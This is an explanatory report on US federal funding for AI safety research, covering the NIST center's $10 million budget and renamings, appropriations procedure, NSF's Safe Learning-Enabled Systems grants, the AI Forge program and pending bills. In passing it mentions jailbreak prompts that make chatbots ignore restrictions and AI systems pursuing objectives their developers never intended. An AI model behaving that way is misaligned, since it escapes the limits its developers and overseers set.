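# US federal funding for AI safety research and the dispute in Congress over its size

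## How Congress sets the money for AI safety research

The United States government pays for AI safety research, meaning work to find, measure or prevent harmful behavior by AI systems, mainly through two agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, houses a small center that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent agency, gives research grants, mostly to universities. The NIST center began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice since then, and gets about $10 million a year. Some members of Congress want it to have ten times as much. In the House, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, proposed $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through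 2029. (A federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes its name from the year in which it ends.)

### What counts as safety research

AI safety research includes testing, standards and measurement, and academic research on reliable systems. In testing, specialists question or attack a model to learn whether it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In standards and measurement work, which is slower, an agency specifies how to run such tests so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. The NIST center does both. Academic researchers, whose work is further from any particular product, look for ways to build AI whose behavior stays within known limits. NSF funds this research, and in 2023 it announced a grant program for it called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

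These categories overlap. In November 2026, for example, the center asked for public comment on a draft that is standards work but deals with testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that federal agencies have adopted since an executive order of September 29, 2026. NSF's page on its AI research, *Super Intelligence*, carries a notice about the change. Anyone searching budget documents now has to look under both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence".

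The government does not count AI safety research separately, so total federal funding for it is hard to state. The latest official figure for all federal AI research and development is just over $2.8 billion, the amount the president requested for fiscal 2026. It comes from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies.

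That figure has two parts. NITRD, the interagency program that collects the numbers, distinguishes "core" AI research from AI work inside projects whose main subject is something else. Research on how an attacker might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals belongs to the core. Work on robots goes under robotics, and the AI portion of it comes back into the total as a "crosscut". Adding the council's two sets of figures gives the following:

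| Federal AI research and development, $ millions | FY2024 (actual) | FY2025 (estimated) | FY2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work in other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |
| of which NIST | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| of which NSF | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |

The council sorts all federal computing research into twelve categories, and safety is not one of them. The closest match is a paragraph in the AI category on the "security and resilience of AI systems", which includes research to make systems easier to interpret, control and steer. Many safety researchers would recognize this as their field. But the council gives no dollar figure for this research, and the same paragraph also covers defense against AI-driven cyberattacks and the exposure of data.

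The $2.8 billion is the president's request, which went to Congress in May 2025. Congress settled on its own numbers in January 2026, four months before the council published its report. So the steep fall in the last column is between estimated budgets and a proposal that Congress had already replaced. The count also excludes classified programs, as the budget-analysis service Federal Budget IQ points out. And agencies describe their own spending differently. NSF puts its AI investment at "over $700 million each year", which matches none of the three NSF figures in the table.

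The NIST center's $10 million is about a third of one percent of the $2.8 billion. This percentage leaves out NSF's safety grants and whatever the military spends on making its own AI systems dependable, so it is not the safety share of federal AI research.

### From the president's request to the spending plan

NIST and NSF get their yearly money from the same law, the Commerce, Justice, Science appropriations act. It also funds the FBI, federal prisons, the census and NASA, and it totaled $82.6 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The center's $10 million is about one dollar in every eight thousand of that total.

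Work on each year's act starts long before the year begins. Gates and Szakal (2026) describe the sequence for NIST in *NIST Budget Update*. The agency sends its request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the secretary's priorities and submits it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's budget. The president then sends the full budget to Congress as a proposal, which Congress is free to ignore.

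Next, the House and Senate appropriations committees write separate bills, which they amend and vote on in sessions called markups. Negotiators reconcile the two versions, both chambers pass a single text, and the president signs it. The final amount can differ greatly from the president's request. For fiscal 2026, the president requested $707.2 million for NIST's own research and development, and Congress provided $843.9 million.

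After a spending bill becomes law, the agency prepares a spending plan, which other parts of the executive branch review. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. When Gates and Szakal gave their update on March 27, NIST's fiscal 2026 plan was still under review, and the request for fiscal 2027 was still with the White House.

The fiscal 2026 law has no separate line for the AI center. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's research account one sum of $1,249,239,000. About a third of that is for outside projects that members of Congress chose. By contrast, a program that advises small manufacturers has its own line, at $175 million.

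The appropriations committees put the figure for AI safety research in the explanatory statement, which accompanies the bill and contains their instructions to each agency on how to divide its money. Section 4 of the fiscal 2026 act gives this statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a joint statement from a House and Senate conference committee. Agencies ordinarily follow these instructions, partly because the same committees will write their next budget.

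In a spending instruction, "no less than" sets a minimum and "up to" sets a maximum. In the fiscal 2026 statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, the committees directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to the center. NIST would break the first instruction if it spent only $50 million on that work, but it could give the center $6 million and still comply with the second. People who say that the center "gets" $10 million are usually citing the maximum.

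An authorization is a law that creates a program and may set how much Congress can later give it, but it provides no money. In the Obernolte and Trahan draft, $100 million a year is "authorized to be appropriated" to the center, while in the fiscal 2026 spending act the sums "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". If Congress passed the draft, the center would have a legal basis and a target, but the appropriations committees could still give it $10 million, or nothing. Congress can also fund a program without first passing a law to establish it, as it did with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up on its own initiative.

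If Congress has not finished its spending bills by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running near the previous year's level. Suppose both committees have agreed to raise a program from $10 million to $20 million. Under the stopgap, the program keeps spending at the $10 million rate. If Congress passes the full act in March, the increase arrives with half the year gone. If the stopgap lasts until the fiscal year ends in September, the increase never takes effect, and its supporters have to start again with the next year's bill. A new program is even worse off because it has no earlier funding level to carry forward.

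### The first $10 million

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Fiscal 2024 had started a month earlier, and the president had sent Congress his budget request for that year long before, so the request could not have included the institute. Congress would have to add any money for it during the final negotiations.

On January 5, 2024, Republican Senators Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell of Washington and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico wrote to the Senate's lead appropriators to request $10 million to establish the AI Safety Institute at NIST. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* reported that the senators understood NIST would use the money to hire staff, speed up its work on testing environments, fund joint research partnerships and help coordinate private companies'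 participation. The new staff would include experts in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Two days after the letter, congressional leaders reached a deal on overall spending for the year, but Congress took two more months to turn it into law. In early March, agencies were still operating at fiscal 2023 levels, MeriTalk reported. Those levels included nothing for the institute, which did not exist when they were set. Congress then passed the Commerce, Justice, Science bill as one of six in a $460 billion package. President Biden signed the package that month, Ripon Advance reported, more than five months into the fiscal year.

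Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* that NIST would receive "up to $10 million" for the institute, and called the money a strong down payment. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers environments for evaluating emerging risks. The four senators also welcomed the outcome in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, which gave the sum as "$10 million in initial funding", without the words "up to".

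*NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), which the agency presented on June 11, 2024, reports that Congress cut funding for NIST's own research programs from $890 million to $857 million. Out of that smaller sum, NIST would "reprogram" up to $10 million for the institute, meaning it would move the money from other uses within the same account. Readers of either announcement might have thought that NIST's budget had grown by $10 million to pay for the institute.

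The same slides show that the research account as a whole rose from $953 million to $1,080 million, which someone defending the fiscal 2024 act could fairly cite. But the growth came entirely from funding for projects that members of Congress had picked for their home states and districts, which rose from $62.5 million to about $223 million. Szakal labeled these "pass through" funds. They go through NIST to outside recipients, so NIST could not have used them to hire AI testers.

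So Congress funded the institute's first budget from a shrinking account. If the institute used its full $10 million, NIST had about $847 million for all its other research, about $43 million, or 5 percent, less than the year before. In line with the act and its explanatory statement, NIST planned to hold sixteen activities at their fiscal 2023 levels. These ranged from quantum information science and cybersecurity to the study of pyrrhotite, a mineral that makes concrete foundations crumble. The general cut and the institute's funding therefore both had to come out of NIST's other activities.

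## The budget of the NIST center from fiscal 2025 to 2027

The NIST center's funding has not changed since its first budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). During those years, the Biden administration requested much more money for NIST's AI work, the Trump administration tried to cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter, and the center changed its name twice.

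| NIST center, $ millions | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 | | | | 10 |
| FY2026 | | up to 10 | | up to 10 |
| FY2027 | | up to 15 | | not settled |

Much of the table is blank because budget documents often give a figure for NIST or its research account but not for the center.

### Fiscal 2025: an increase that lapsed

President Biden requested $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025. One press account describes the request as $50 million for the US AI Safety Institute. The sums are so close that they are probably the same increase, rounded up in the press account and attributed entirely to the institute. The table does not list the $47.7 million as a request for the center because it was for NIST's AI work in general.

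Senate appropriators backed the increase, but their bill never became law, so the increase lapsed. Instead of a regular Commerce, Justice, Science act for fiscal 2025, Congress passed a stopgap that ran to the end of September 2025, the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* cites that act as the source of the year's money.

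The stopgap changed some of the previous year's levels. It removed money for earmarks, the projects that members of Congress pick (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This made NIST's research account much smaller but left the amount for its own laboratories unchanged. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272*, which compares the committee's fiscal 2026 numbers with the year before, implies a fiscal 2025 research account of $857.2 million. That matches what NIST had for its own research in fiscal 2024.

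NIST could have tried to fund the $47.7 million AI increase itself, but it would have had to take the whole amount, between 5 and 6 percent of its research money, from other laboratory work.

### From Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards should no longer hold innovators back. The center was to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

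CAISI would still write voluntary guidelines, make agreements with AI companies and test their models. But the department told it to look only for risks the department called demonstrable, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The department also gave the center the jobs of examining AI systems from rival countries for security flaws and hidden influence, and opposing what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

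In their fiscal 2026 report, House appropriators recommended up to $10 million for CAISI to assess the national security capabilities of the most advanced Chinese and American models. NIST was to measure how capable the Chinese models were, estimate how far they trailed American ones, forecast their progress, and look into Chinese attempts to exploit American models. In a separate paragraph, the appropriators told NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and test methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation" and stressed the importance of testing models before companies release them. That paragraph gave no dollar figure and did not mention CAISI.

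### The proposed cut of fiscal 2026

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, on stated grounds unrelated to AI. According to the budget entry, reproduced by the climate-policy site Hill Heat (2025), the cut would eliminate climate and environmental grants, such as those of NIST's Circular Economy Program, which concerns reusing and recycling materials. MeriTalk quoted a further complaint that NIST had funded curricula that "advance a radical climate agenda".

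More than half of the cut would have come from closing the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million program that advises small manufacturers, so climate grants cannot account for most of it. By the House committee's comparisons, about $148 million more would have come from NIST's research account.

According to the National Science and Technology Council's figures, the administration's request would cut NIST's AI research by about 2.5 percent, compared with 17 percent for the research account as a whole.

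The House committee raised NIST's total budget by nearly $123 million, which MeriTalk reported as a rejection of the proposed cuts. The committee saved the manufacturing program but accepted the cut to NIST's laboratories. It put $271.6 million of the $980 million research account into earmarks, which left $708.4 million for NIST's own research, slightly less than the president had requested.

The Senate Appropriations Committee was more generous. According to the committee's summary, its bill provided $1.605 billion for NIST and rejected the proposal "to slash NIST research and standards work by $150 million". The bill also added $40 million for repairs to NIST's research buildings.

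The next table separates earmarks from the money NIST could spend on its own research. Most of the request figures are inferred from the committees' comparisons. The table's figure for the fiscal 2026 research request is slightly higher than the $707.2 million that NIST reports.

| NIST, $ millions | Total | Research account | of which earmarks | NIST's own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 final | 1,156.9 | 857.2 | 0 | 857.2 |
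| FY2026 request | 833.4 | 708.7 | 0 | 708.7 |
| FY2026 House committee | 1,279.8 | 980.0 | 271.6 | 708.4 |
| FY2026 Senate committee | 1,605 | about 1,000 | | |
| FY2026 final | 1,847.1 | 1,249.2 | 405.3 | 843.9 |
| FY2027 request | | | | about 729 |
| FY2027 House committee | 1,299.8 | 1,000.0 | 274.6 | 725.4 |
| FY2027 Senate committee | about 1,100 | | | |

Negotiators agreed on fiscal 2026 funding levels in December 2025, after a record-long government shutdown. The administration announced its support for the compromise bill on January 7, 2026, although the bill gave NIST more than twice what the president had requested. The House passed it the next day by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate passed it a week later by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

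Congress also responded directly to the climate argument. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, the joint explanatory statement for the law, sets a minimum of $52 million for NIST's climate and energy measurement. It also allows circular economy work, which the president's budget had singled out for elimination, to continue at up to its fiscal 2024 level.

Appropriators could fairly say they had rejected the cut, but funding for NIST's own research still fell by about $13 million. The research account grew by $392 million from its fiscal 2025 level, but $405 million of the account went to earmarks. Including building projects for outside institutions, earmarks made up $663 million of NIST's $1.847 billion budget, or more than a third.

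### Whether the $10 million is part of the $55 million

The explanatory statement sets a $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work and, in the next sentence of the same paragraph, a $10 million maximum for CAISI. The sentence on CAISI begins "Within the funds provided".

The $10 million is naturally read as part of the $55 million, not in addition to it for a total of $65 million. "The funds provided" could in principle mean the whole research account, but the nearest funds in the text are the $55 million in the sentence before. A coalition letter to House appropriators (2026) also describes the money as $55 million for AI "with $10 million allocated to" the center. On this reading, if NIST spends exactly the $55 million minimum, at least $45 million of it goes to AI work outside the center.

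The claim that the government spends only $10 million on AI safety at NIST leaves out the other $45 million, some of which pays for measurement research that the center's testers may well use. The paragraph does not divide that $45 million further, so it gives no basis for a larger safety figure either.

NIST also had little freedom to raise the center's share during the year. The statement forbids agencies to reallocate money or reorganize activities beyond what it provides without a formal request to the appropriations committees. Such requests were due by July 1, 2026, except in extraordinary circumstances. If the Commerce Department had decided in August that the center needed $20 million, it would have had to explain to both committees why the circumstances were extraordinary and get their approval.

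The final text provides the $10 million for "AI research, standards, and testing", a broader purpose than the evaluations of Chinese and American models that the House committee had proposed. But the negotiators also adopted the House's detailed instructions on those evaluations and two Senate instructions on testing models, one of them about foreign models. These instructions gave the center more work without increasing its funding.

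One of the adopted House instructions gave NIST 90 days from the law's enactment, until April 23, 2026, to tell several House committees what resources, staff and operational capability it would need to evaluate Chinese models and compare them with American ones. NIST had already missed the March 9 deadline for agencies to send the committees their spending plans, and its plan was still under review later that month.

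### Fiscal 2027: a proposed $15 million

The president's fiscal 2027 request again sought less for NIST. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts the House figure for the agency's own research at $725 million, $4 million below the request, which implies a request of about $729 million. The president also proposed for a second time to end the manufacturing partnership. A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists the program's $175 million as entirely above the request.

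The House committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), gives NIST's research account $1 billion. The center's figure is, as usual, in the accompanying report, and the version that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) printed for the markup provides "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI.

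That would be the center's first increase, by as much as half, but NIST would have to use part of the $15 million for a new grant program on hardware security and "secure location verification" for AI chips, meaning ways to confirm where a chip is. These methods could help the government detect chips smuggled to countries where American exporters may not sell them. NIST would then use the program's results to write voluntary standards.

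The report does not specify how much of the $15 million should go to the grants. If they received more than $5 million, the center would have less for its other work than the $10 million it had before.

The committee gave NIST other AI assignments. Within 180 days of enactment, NIST would have to produce a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use in federal agencies, a task the committee connects to CAISI. The same deadline would apply to guidance on the security of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The committee also wants standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. None of these assignments comes with its own funding. The NIST section of the report also omits the minimum for AI research that Congress set for fiscal 2026, so NIST's AI work outside the center would have less protection.

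Under the House bill, NIST would absorb all this while its own research budget fell by about $118 million, or 14 percent, from fiscal 2026. Congress funded the institute's first budget in much the same way. The center's share would still grow, so the committee seems to consider it a priority, if a small one. For comparison, the same report provides up to $8 million for training emergency workers to fly drones and $25 million for forensic science.

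Senate appropriators released their bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. The summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields the money should support. It has no figure for the center and doesn't show whether the $1.1 billion includes earmarks. If it does, the Senate total is about $200 million below the House's. The previous year, the Senate committee had proposed about $325 million more than the House.

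As of early December 2026, federal agencies were operating under a continuing resolution set to expire on December 11. At $10 million a year, the center's share for the 72 days from October 1 is about $2 million. The chip grants are a new program, so they cannot begin under the resolution. If Congress extends the resolution through September, as it did for fiscal 2025, the center will receive $10 million for a fourth year.

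### The center in late 2026

By the autumn the center had leadership problems that a larger budget alone would not fix. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that the government had hired a director in April and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director.

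The center has also stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. Without published results, outsiders cannot check the center's methods, and buyers of an AI system cannot use its findings. The House instruction that Congress adopted for fiscal 2026 orders the evaluations but does not require NIST to publish them. The center did release its draft on measuring uplift in November, but the draft does not assess any company's model.

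The center was renamed a second time in the same period and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the wider relabeling of AI across federal agencies. NIST had retitled its general web page on AI by September 30, the day after the executive order. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came without a public list of new duties for the center.

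Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. The concern has become more pressing since September, when Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check compliance, and the center would be an obvious choice for the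 job.

Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people able to test advanced models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government needs to be able to recruit them for limited tours of duty.

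White House support would help the center most when the administration writes its next budget request, but it would not guarantee that Congress provides the money. In fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST more than double what the president requested and still limited the center to $10 million.

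## The National Science Foundation's grants for AI safety research

NSF started its grant program for AI safety research before the NIST center existed. On February 27, 2023, it published a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with plans to award $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024, some of it private money. That averages $10 million a year, which is as much as the NIST center later got and about 1.4 percent of what NSF says it invests in AI each year.

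### What applicants had to show

A learning-enabled system has at least one component that learned from data, such as the vision system in a self-driving car. The call for proposals covered vehicles, robots, medicine, criminal justice and finance. It also covered "foundational" systems that developers later adapt to many uses, a description that fits large language models.

NSF left the definition of safety open. Its examples were robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behavior in unfamiliar settings, and reliability when people make mistakes. NSF wanted to prevent crashes and wrong predictions, as well as what it called silent failures, such as a system reporting high confidence about data unlike anything it was trained on, or competently achieving an objective its developers never intended. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI consider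 unintended objectives the central problem, and NSF's call lists them alongside ordinary engineering faults.

The call was stricter about evidence. Developers usually test a machine learning system on a fixed set of examples and count the errors, which gives little assurance about conditions missing from the set. A proof that covers every possible input would be much stronger, but NSF acknowledged that it "may be difficult, if not impossible". (Michael Littman, who headed one of the NSF divisions involved, was more ambitious. He described the challenge as developing completely safe software, according to the Potomac Officers Club.)

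So NSF asked for something in between. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their whole system and what assumptions about the surroundings that safety depended on. They then had to develop at least partly automated ways of measuring how safe the system was, and check those methods in simulations, prototypes and working systems. As an invented example, a team might claim that a delivery drone will stay two meters away from people on 99.9 percent of flights if the wind is below 40 kilometers an hour. The team would need a method for confirming that percentage and tests to show that the method works.

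NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate at its ordinary task. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That probably ruled out much of the work on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions.

NSF offered two sizes of grant: Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and Synergy projects $800,001 to $1.5 million over up to four. Synergy teams had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, and NSF would return proposals unread if they didn't include such experiments. For each of the two deadlines, May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024, NSF expected to make up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards. At the maximum sizes, those nine awards would total $10 million. Only US universities and nonprofit research or educational organizations could apply, which excluded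 AI companies.

### Open Philanthropy's share

NSF's partners in the program were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaking organization that funds work on risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy lists one $5 million grant to NSF, for NSF to pass on to the research projects. Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant, and the money it directs comes mainly from Good Ventures, so the two partners named in the call probably made a single contribution.

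If the planned $20 million included the $5 million contribution, as the wording of the call suggests, the federal government was to pay $15 million, or 75 percent. That comes to $7.5 million a year, somewhat less than the NIST center's budget. If the contribution was in addition to the $20 million, the federal share was 80 percent.

NSF ran its usual peer review, in which three to ten outside experts typically assess each proposal, and made the final funding decisions itself. The two private partners could observe the process, see the proposals and read reviews without the reviewers' names. They also receive information from the grantees' annual and final reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The partners had more opportunity to influence the program before the review began, when NSF was deciding what research to ask for. The call for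 proposals describes the program as building on the "joint goals" of all three organizations.

Private money makes up much less than a quarter of the funding in a more recent NSF partnership. Moss (2026), in *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science*, announced that the Astera Institute would add up to $20 million to the $380 million NSF is spending on automated laboratories, making the private share at most 5 percent of the total.

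### What the money bought

NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, in 2023. It had planned to award $10 million to nine projects that year. Members of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, won two of the grants, which the lab described that December as first-year awards of the program.

| Universities | Aim of the project |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data outside the normal range when a system is in use |
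| Princeton | Monitor robots and self-driving cars continuously and intervene when needed |
| Virginia Tech; UC Berkeley | Stress-test AI in power systems against rare events |
| Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Give reinforcement learning the safety guarantees it lacks |
| Pennsylvania | Train a robot under precise safety rules |
| Harvard | Develop checks and fail-safes for generative AI, with mathematical assurances |
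| Illinois; South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes and obstacles |
| Pennsylvania; UC Berkeley | Balance safety risks against the need to collect data in unknown environments |
| Virginia | Find and fix failures in self-driving software |
| Nebraska–Lincoln; Augusta | Verify the safety of autonomous systems that learn |
| UCLA; Illinois | Assess and enforce safety in AI that generates output in sequence |

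At least six of the projects deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. Only two, Harvard's and the one led by UCLA, focus on generative AI. This emphasis reflects the program's origins. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that brought the grantees together with other safety researchers, calls autonomous systems in control and robotics the "catalyst" for the program. The report also suggests that these systems were easier to start with because safety is less well defined, and depends more on context, for chatbots and medical advice. For example, an engineer can express the rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian as a condition on distances, but it is much harder to specify what a chatbot must never tell a distressed user.

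One of the Pennsylvania projects applies the program's requirements to a kitchen robot. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by rewards, and some errors, such as spilling boiling water, would be dangerous. According to the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the researchers planned to begin with a logical language for specifying what the robot must do, in what order, and what it must avoid. They would attach visual examples to instructions such as "boil water" so that the robot could recognize whether the water is boiling. The robot would also need to detect when it is uncertain about what it sees, and to check its own work as it goes. The researchers would then test the robot in situations where it was most likely to fail, first in simulation and later in a mock kitchen, where it would cook pasta and set a table.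 Work began in October 2023, and as a Synergy project it cost at least $800,001.

The Nebraska–Augusta team works on verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated requirement. Augusta University's project page gives the example of avoiding collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The researchers want both a yes-or-no answer and a measure of how safe the system is, since a "no" doesn't distinguish a car that fails once in a million trips from one that fails every day. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which can grow very quickly with the size of the neural network. Xiang's 2025 progress report, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, lists two ways to make networks easier to verify: building a system out of small networks with transitions between them, and trustworthy compression of a network.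 Both would help with the networks inside vehicles, but frontier language models are vastly larger, and verifying one this way is still far off.

Researchers at the University of Virginia set out to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, and then to improve the software to prevent the same failures. NSF funded a similar project at Purdue University in the second round. The Purdue researchers focus on near-collisions and examine the software's interacting modules to find and repair the faulty part.

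The Purdue grant is one of two second-round awards listed by CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems. The other went to the Georgia Institute of Technology, for combining learning methods that use a model of the system with methods that don't. Both grants run from October 2024 to September 2027. The listing has no amounts, and NSF's archived program page has no total for the round, so the documented total is still the first round's $10.9 million, a little over half of the planned $20 million. Two grants at the maximum size would use only $3 million of the remaining $9.1 million or so. NSF therefore probably made other grants, and the true total is probably closer to $20 million.

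NSF's spending on AI safety research goes beyond these grants. Littman also mentioned the Robust Intelligence program, which funds research on the power and limits of the core algorithms behind AI. Some of its grants could reasonably count as safety research.

### After the second round

The program's researchers held their annual meeting in Philadelphia on February 26, 2025. The meeting was also a workshop meant to "broaden the scope" of the program, according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. The participants proposed a new research agenda that extended beyond robots to AI applications more generally.

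NSF has not reopened the *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program to pay for that agenda, and it has marked both the call and the program page as archived. The call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, and NSF held both of the rounds it had promised, so this was not a cancellation.

There is also no sign that NSF cut off any of the existing grants in 2025 or 2026, though the evidence is thin. The Nebraska–Augusta team was still reporting progress in 2025. In April 2026 GrantEngine, a commercial grants database, listed an NSF project co-funded by Open Philanthropy and due to run until July 31, 2027, but such listings give the planned end date and may not show an early termination. The two second-round grants that CPS-VO lists are due to end in September 2027. Unless NSF starts a similar program, its dedicated funding for this kind of research will then largely run out.

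### AI Forge

NSF's newest program in the field is AI Forge, a joint program with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military. NSF announced it in June 2026, with the NIST center as a close collaborator. The program covers three areas of research. The aim of interpretability research is to make the behavior and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Control research involves seeking verifiable evidence that a model stays within set bounds, and ways to keep human control over more capable future systems. The aim of adversarial robustness research is to keep systems working properly under deliberate attack, the subject that Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded.

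The main purpose of the research is national security. The agenda consists of 15 challenges from a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. NSF argues that industry gives many of these problems too little attention because solving them has no immediate commercial use. Much of the work would still count as AI safety research, since a method for keeping a military model within bounds could also work on a civilian one. But the agencies also hope the research will speed up AI adoption, and they chose the challenges with military and intelligence users in mind.

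DARPA told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. But GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, listed a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million, including overhead, on its page *About AI Forge*. Computing costs are separate from the main project budget. About seven projects at that cap would total as much as the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants. Neither agency's page on AI Forge gives a total budget or the split between the two agencies.

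The selection process also differs from NSF's usual peer review. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, passes the abstracts to a governing council, which invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part but need approval before the pitch stage, which could burden university AI groups that rely on international students. Teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so outsiders should be able to use and check it.

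A one-year project suits a field that changes as fast as AI, and the agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months. But doctoral students' research usually takes several years, so one-year projects suit them less well. The kitchen robot project, which includes a new rule language, monitoring methods and physical tests, would be hard to finish in 12 months.

AI Forge has begun taking proposals but had no publicly listed grants by late October. Nearly 130 universities answered the initial request for information, which closed on June 22. By late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first cycle as closed, and another of the company's pages listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. On October 24, DARPA's *AI Forge* page still listed no awards and stated that the program "will establish" the forum that is to fund the research. GovSignals expects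 new calls about every six months, so the next would come in early 2027.

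## Bills for a larger budget and the arguments for and against

Since 2024, members of Congress have written several bills that would give the NIST center a basis in law. The funding in these bills ranges from zero to $100 million a year. Congress has enacted none of them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Date | Authorized for the center | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 (S. 4178) | Cantwell, Young and seven others | April 18, 2024 | Cost not estimated | Expired in January 2025 |
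| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) | Young, Cantwell, Blackburn, Hickenlooper | February 26, 2026 | No sum | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu | April 2026 | $10 million, FY2027 only | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | June 2, 2026 | $100 million a year, FY2027–2029 | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte | June 2026 | $20 million a year, FY2027–2032 | Passed the House Science Committee |

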